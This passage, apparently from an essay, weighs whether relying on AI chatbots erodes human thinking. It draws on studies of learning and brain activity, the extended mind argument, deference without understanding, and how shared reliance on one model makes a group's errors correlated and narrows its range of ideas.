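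In a multi-week study reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people did better with AI in each session but didn't detectably improve at answering before they saw its advice, and their accuracy on new questions just after using it declined over the weeks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has the longest record, with millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the conclusion depends on comparing problems that a chatbot could easily solve with ones that it couldn't.

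### Effort that moves elsewhere

A person who thinks less about a task may be thinking about something more useful instead. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But according to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), the survey also found that people shifted effort from producing material to verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

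These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show whether anyone's thinking got worse. Someone who rightly trusts an AI with routine emails will also report less critical thinking.

Brain recordings raise the same difficulty. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Activity in different brain regions was least closely linked in the ChatGPT group. The researchers called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt", and the study attracted much attention and criticism. Its sample was small, as Liu and colleagues point out, and only 18 people returned for the session in which the groups swapped conditions. In that session, the people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so three times.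 A person who gets help with an essay has less to do, so less brain activity during the task doesn't show that they have become less capable.

People can safely shift their effort from producing work to checking it only if they know how to check it. Shen and Tamkin's result is troubling because, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the largest gap between the two groups of programmers was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. An experienced programmer who moves from writing code to checking it already has that skill, but a beginner who starts with checking may never have learned it.

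### Could a chatbot be part of the mind?

This worry assumes a boundary between a person's own abilities and those of their tools. Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. If they are right, a person who relies on a suitable tool has moved an ability to another part of their mind and has not necessarily lost it.

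Not every tool qualifies. Otto's notebook meets four conditions, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last is necessary:

- He uses it constantly and rarely acts without it where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

A chatbot on a phone can meet the first two conditions for a heavy user. It meets the third only for people who adopt its answers with little or no scrutiny, which has the awkward result that the chatbot would be part of a careless user's mind but only a tool for a careful one. It generally fails the fourth because it composes new answers that the user has never considered. A chatbot that only searches the user's own notes would come much closer to Otto's notebook.

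Later versions of the idea replace automatic acceptance with stricter conditions. Riva and colleagues describe a framework in which an AI system extends a person's thinking if the exchange is reciprocal, reliable, transparent and personalised, and if the person's trust matches the system's reliability. This is a better standard for advice, but matching trust to reliability requires an ability that, according to the original argument, people may lose.

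Using a tool also differs from consulting an adviser. Lack and colleagues class calculators and maps as cognitive artifacts, which help people do a task more reliably and which people trust based on experience. People treat chatbots more like authorities. If a user asks a chatbot what to believe about a contract and accepts its answer, it seems more natural to say that the user took advice than that part of the user's own mind read the contract.

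Even if a chatbot is part of someone's mind, relying on it may leave them worse off. They could be in trouble if they lose access to it, as Otto is if somebody steals his notebook. The combined system may also reason badly. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A mind with an unreliable part still needs another part that can catch the errors.

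### True beliefs without understanding

Suppose an AI system correctly tells a gardener that irregular watering is making the tomatoes rot at the base. The gardener now has a true belief and can save the crop. Many philosophers would say the gardener still doesn't understand the problem, because understanding requires grasping how one thing depends on another. Someone who knew that irregular watering keeps calcium from reaching the fruit could work out what to expect from a storm after a dry month, or why adding calcium to the soil may not help.

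Critics of deference add that people should be able to answer for what they believe. If a gardener relies on an AI to explain why a plant is failing, and a neighbour blames a disease instead, the gardener can only repeat that the AI said otherwise. A gardener who relied on a botanist would also have to pass the question on, but the botanist could defend the claim and take responsibility for it.

Defenders of deference reply that nearly everyone is in this position about nearly everything. Few people who know the age of the earth could explain how geologists measured it. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that patients have good reason to trust doctors despite not having their training. A person can defend such a belief by showing that its source is reliable, which is often a better reason than any argument they could make themselves. On the total evidence view, they can also weigh the source's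 conclusion against what else they know.

This reply is convincing when one person relies on AI for one subject. Nobody can understand everything, and the gardener may prefer to spend the time on music. It is less convincing if nobody understands the subject well enough to notice when the AI is wrong. Patients can safely defer to doctors because the doctors spent years learning to make medical judgments themselves. If beginners in a profession give AI the tasks that earlier beginners learned from, the profession may later lack people who can supervise the AI.

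An AI system can also explain its conclusions, though the critics tend to assume that it supplies only the conclusions. The gardener could ask it why irregular watering has this effect, follow the explanation and test it against last year's crop. In the undergraduates' experiment, students most often used the chatbot to explain concepts. An explanation can leave people overconfident, as the Turkish students were about the hints, but if they can apply it to new cases, they have gained some of the understanding that the critics value.

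### When everyone asks the same model

Deferring to AI can make a group less accurate even when it makes every member more accurate. Suppose nine doctors vote on a diagnosis with two possible answers. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an AI system that is right 90% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 90% of the time.

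| Doctors who follow the AI | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Two | 98% |
| Four | 93% |
| Five or more | 90% |

Once five doctors follow the AI, its answer wins every vote, however the other doctors vote. The doctors could avoid this by writing down their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. Real doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their mistakes aren't fully independent even without the AI, and the loss of accuracy from following it would be smaller in practice.

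Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to favour the questions and methods that suit those tools, so that science produces more while people understand less. This narrowing is hard for scientists to notice because they may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with AI.

Later evidence partly supports them. Riva and colleagues describe an analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers, which found that scientists who adopted AI published more and were cited more. But research that used AI concentrated on a narrower range of topics, mostly ones with plenty of data. The analysis covers several generations of AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots. Scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may also have been more likely to adopt AI.

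Experiments give mixed results on whether AI makes people's writing more alike. In one with 293 writers, which Riva and colleagues also describe, story ideas from GPT-4 made each story more creative but the stories more similar to one another. In another, people rewarded for originality copied fewer of the AI's suggestions and wrote more varied texts, though these still varied less than texts written without AI. But Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI wrote essays that were no more alike than those of students without it.

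These experiments measured only how similar people's texts were, not whether people made the same mistakes. People can also become more alike because they are all getting closer to the truth. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made their decisions more accurate where there was a right answer.

The danger is greater when people stop consulting anything other than AI. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, so a mistake in a summary can reach many readers with hardly anyone in a position to notice.

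Accurate AI could also leave people with less knowledge to check its answers against. Riva and colleagues describe a mathematical model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues in which good AI recommendations give people less reason to learn for themselves. Under some conditions, people learn so little that the general knowledge they all draw on shrinks. Nobody has observed this outside the model, and experiments that follow individuals for an hour or a week would be unlikely to detect it.
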